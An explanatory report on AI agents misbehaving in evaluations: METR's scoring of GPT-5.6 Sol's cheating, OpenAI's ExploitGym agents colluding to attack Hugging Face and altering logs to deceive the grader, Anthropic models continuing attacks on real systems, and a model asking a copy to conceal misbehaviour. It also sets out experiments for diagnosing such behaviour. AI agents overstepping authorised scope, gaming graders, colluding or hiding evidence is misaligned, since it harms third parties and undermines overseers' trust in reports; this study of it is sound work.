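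Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the job as asked, but it may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't found another way. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets a passing score by any means. Leaving out runs with cheating avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

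METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness, and it adds that the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. METR concluded that the model wasn't far ahead of others in software and research, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

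### Agents that attacked real systems during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems. Each agent had to break into a practice target through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

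At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI hadn't known it was hacking and may not have considered its work cheating. It cited a technical report by Hugging Face, one of whose writers said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Four weeks later, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presented evidence that the agents did know the attack was outside their task. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent six days at OpenAI with access to about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote before they acted.

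The instructions made clear that agents should use only the specified weakness. Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged the same limit and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the task. One agent recognised malicious activity and refused to join, but ethical doubts rarely stopped the others.

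The agents were wrong about how OpenAI would grade them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most had already got the correct answer by cheating. They believed the grader would also check whether they had used the specified weakness, so they kept looking for a way to make the answer look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, and the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

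This mistake is also good evidence that the agents understood the rule. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents worked hard to alter the records of their own actions so that the grader wouldn't see how they had got the answer. Someone who thinks a method is allowed has no reason to hide it. This evidence comes from what the agents did, so it holds even if their written reasoning doesn't accurately explain why they acted.

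Trying to get a better score doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some gave up their own chance of passing to collect information for others. Agents may also have taken each other's messages as instructions, since OpenAI had trained them to work together in some settings. OpenAI describes one agent that reasoned it shouldn't do unauthorised harm and paused. Another agent then set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

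The agents' transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents involved, to find and summarise the important parts. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The search for agents that knew they were doing something unintended covered only 10 to 30 transcripts. The quotations show that some agents knew the attack was out of scope, but not how many of the 700 did.

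Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. According to BTW Media, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company running the tests had left them connected.

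According to SecurityBrief, Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were real and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it had reached the open internet but convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped its attack once it concluded that the system was real. The false instruction could explain why all three began, but not why Opus continued after recognising its mistake. The incidents involved only six runs, four of them by Opus, so they don't show how each model would usually behave.

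Mythos 5's run is harder to classify. The model acted on a false belief, which makes the attack look like a misunderstanding, but it seems to have dismissed evidence against that belief. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* quotes Anthropic as blaming poor operational security, "motivated reasoning", and the models' willingness to do harm in order to complete a narrow task. Accidental internet access can't fully explain the behaviour either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

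In a later assessment, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The AI agents Anthropic had used to search the transcripts had overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access.

### Telling a misunderstanding from a different goal

Reading an agent's reasoning can suggest why it acted, but an experiment can test the explanation. Suppose a program counts the duplicate invoices left in a company's accounts, and an agent working on them alters the program so that it always reports zero. An engineer can rerun the task many times, changing one thing at a time, to see which change stops the agent from altering the program.

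The engineer can start by describing the request and the altered program to the same model in a fresh conversation and asking whether the user would accept the program. In the original conversation, the model might defend its work or take the question as a hint that it had done something wrong. The engineer should also ask about some acceptable solutions, because a model that objects to everything hasn't shown that it knows the difference. If the model objects only to the altered program, it knows what the user wants, but this doesn't prove that the knowledge played any part when it altered the program. If it accepts the altered program, it has probably misunderstood the request, though it might also be lying.

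Next, the engineer can add an explicit instruction not to touch the checking program. If the agent obeys, the original request may have been unclear, or the agent may have needed a reminder. But it may also have learned to obey direct prohibitions, so its obedience doesn't prove that it had misunderstood the original request. If the agent alters the program anyway, an unclear request isn't the explanation. The engineer can have the agent restate the rule just before it acts, to make sure it hasn't forgotten.

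Finally, the engineer can change the incentive by having a person count the remaining duplicates and telling the agent that the program's count no longer matters. If the agent wanted a good score, it should leave the program alone and look for whatever earns one now. The agent has to be told because it can respond only to the incentives it believes it has. The ExploitGym agents, for example, kept trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI wasn't making.

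The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Why the agent alters the program | Says in a fresh conversation that the user would accept it | Does it after an explicit ban | Does it when it no longer raises the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It misunderstood the request | Yes | No | Yes |
| It knew better but didn't use the knowledge | No | No | Probably |
| It wanted a high score | No | Yes | No |
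| It was following a habit from training | No | Yes | Yes |

o3's answers and its response to METR's instructions fit both of the last two rows. METR changed what it told o3 but not what cheating would gain. It also points out that o3 received no reward for its score on these tests, so the behaviour must have carried over from training. o3 might have been seeking a high score, or it might have been repeating a method that used to earn one. Removing the benefit of cheating would help to distinguish these explanations.

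Giving an agent an acceptable way to stop also changes its incentives. Before the attack on Hugging Face, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI could rerun these 198 tasks and give full credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. If agents then stopped attacking other systems, that would suggest they had been doing it to pass. If they continued, they might be following other agents' requests or failing to recognise that the task was impossible. Running each agent alone would test the influence of the others.

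A similar experiment could test whether Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation because that belief let it continue. Testers could give it the same evidence in two isolated exercises, one where it has to stop if the system is real and one where it can finish the task either way. If it concluded that the system was real much more often in the second exercise, having to stop in the first would be influencing what it believed.

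All these comparisons need many runs. o3 exploited the scoring in 14 of 20 runs when METR described real consequences, but with so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 48% and 85%. With a sample this small, researchers could easily miss a ten-percentage-point drop in cheating caused by an instruction.

A more serious problem is that an agent may behave differently if it recognises a test. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment, and OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, but says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to avoid detection.
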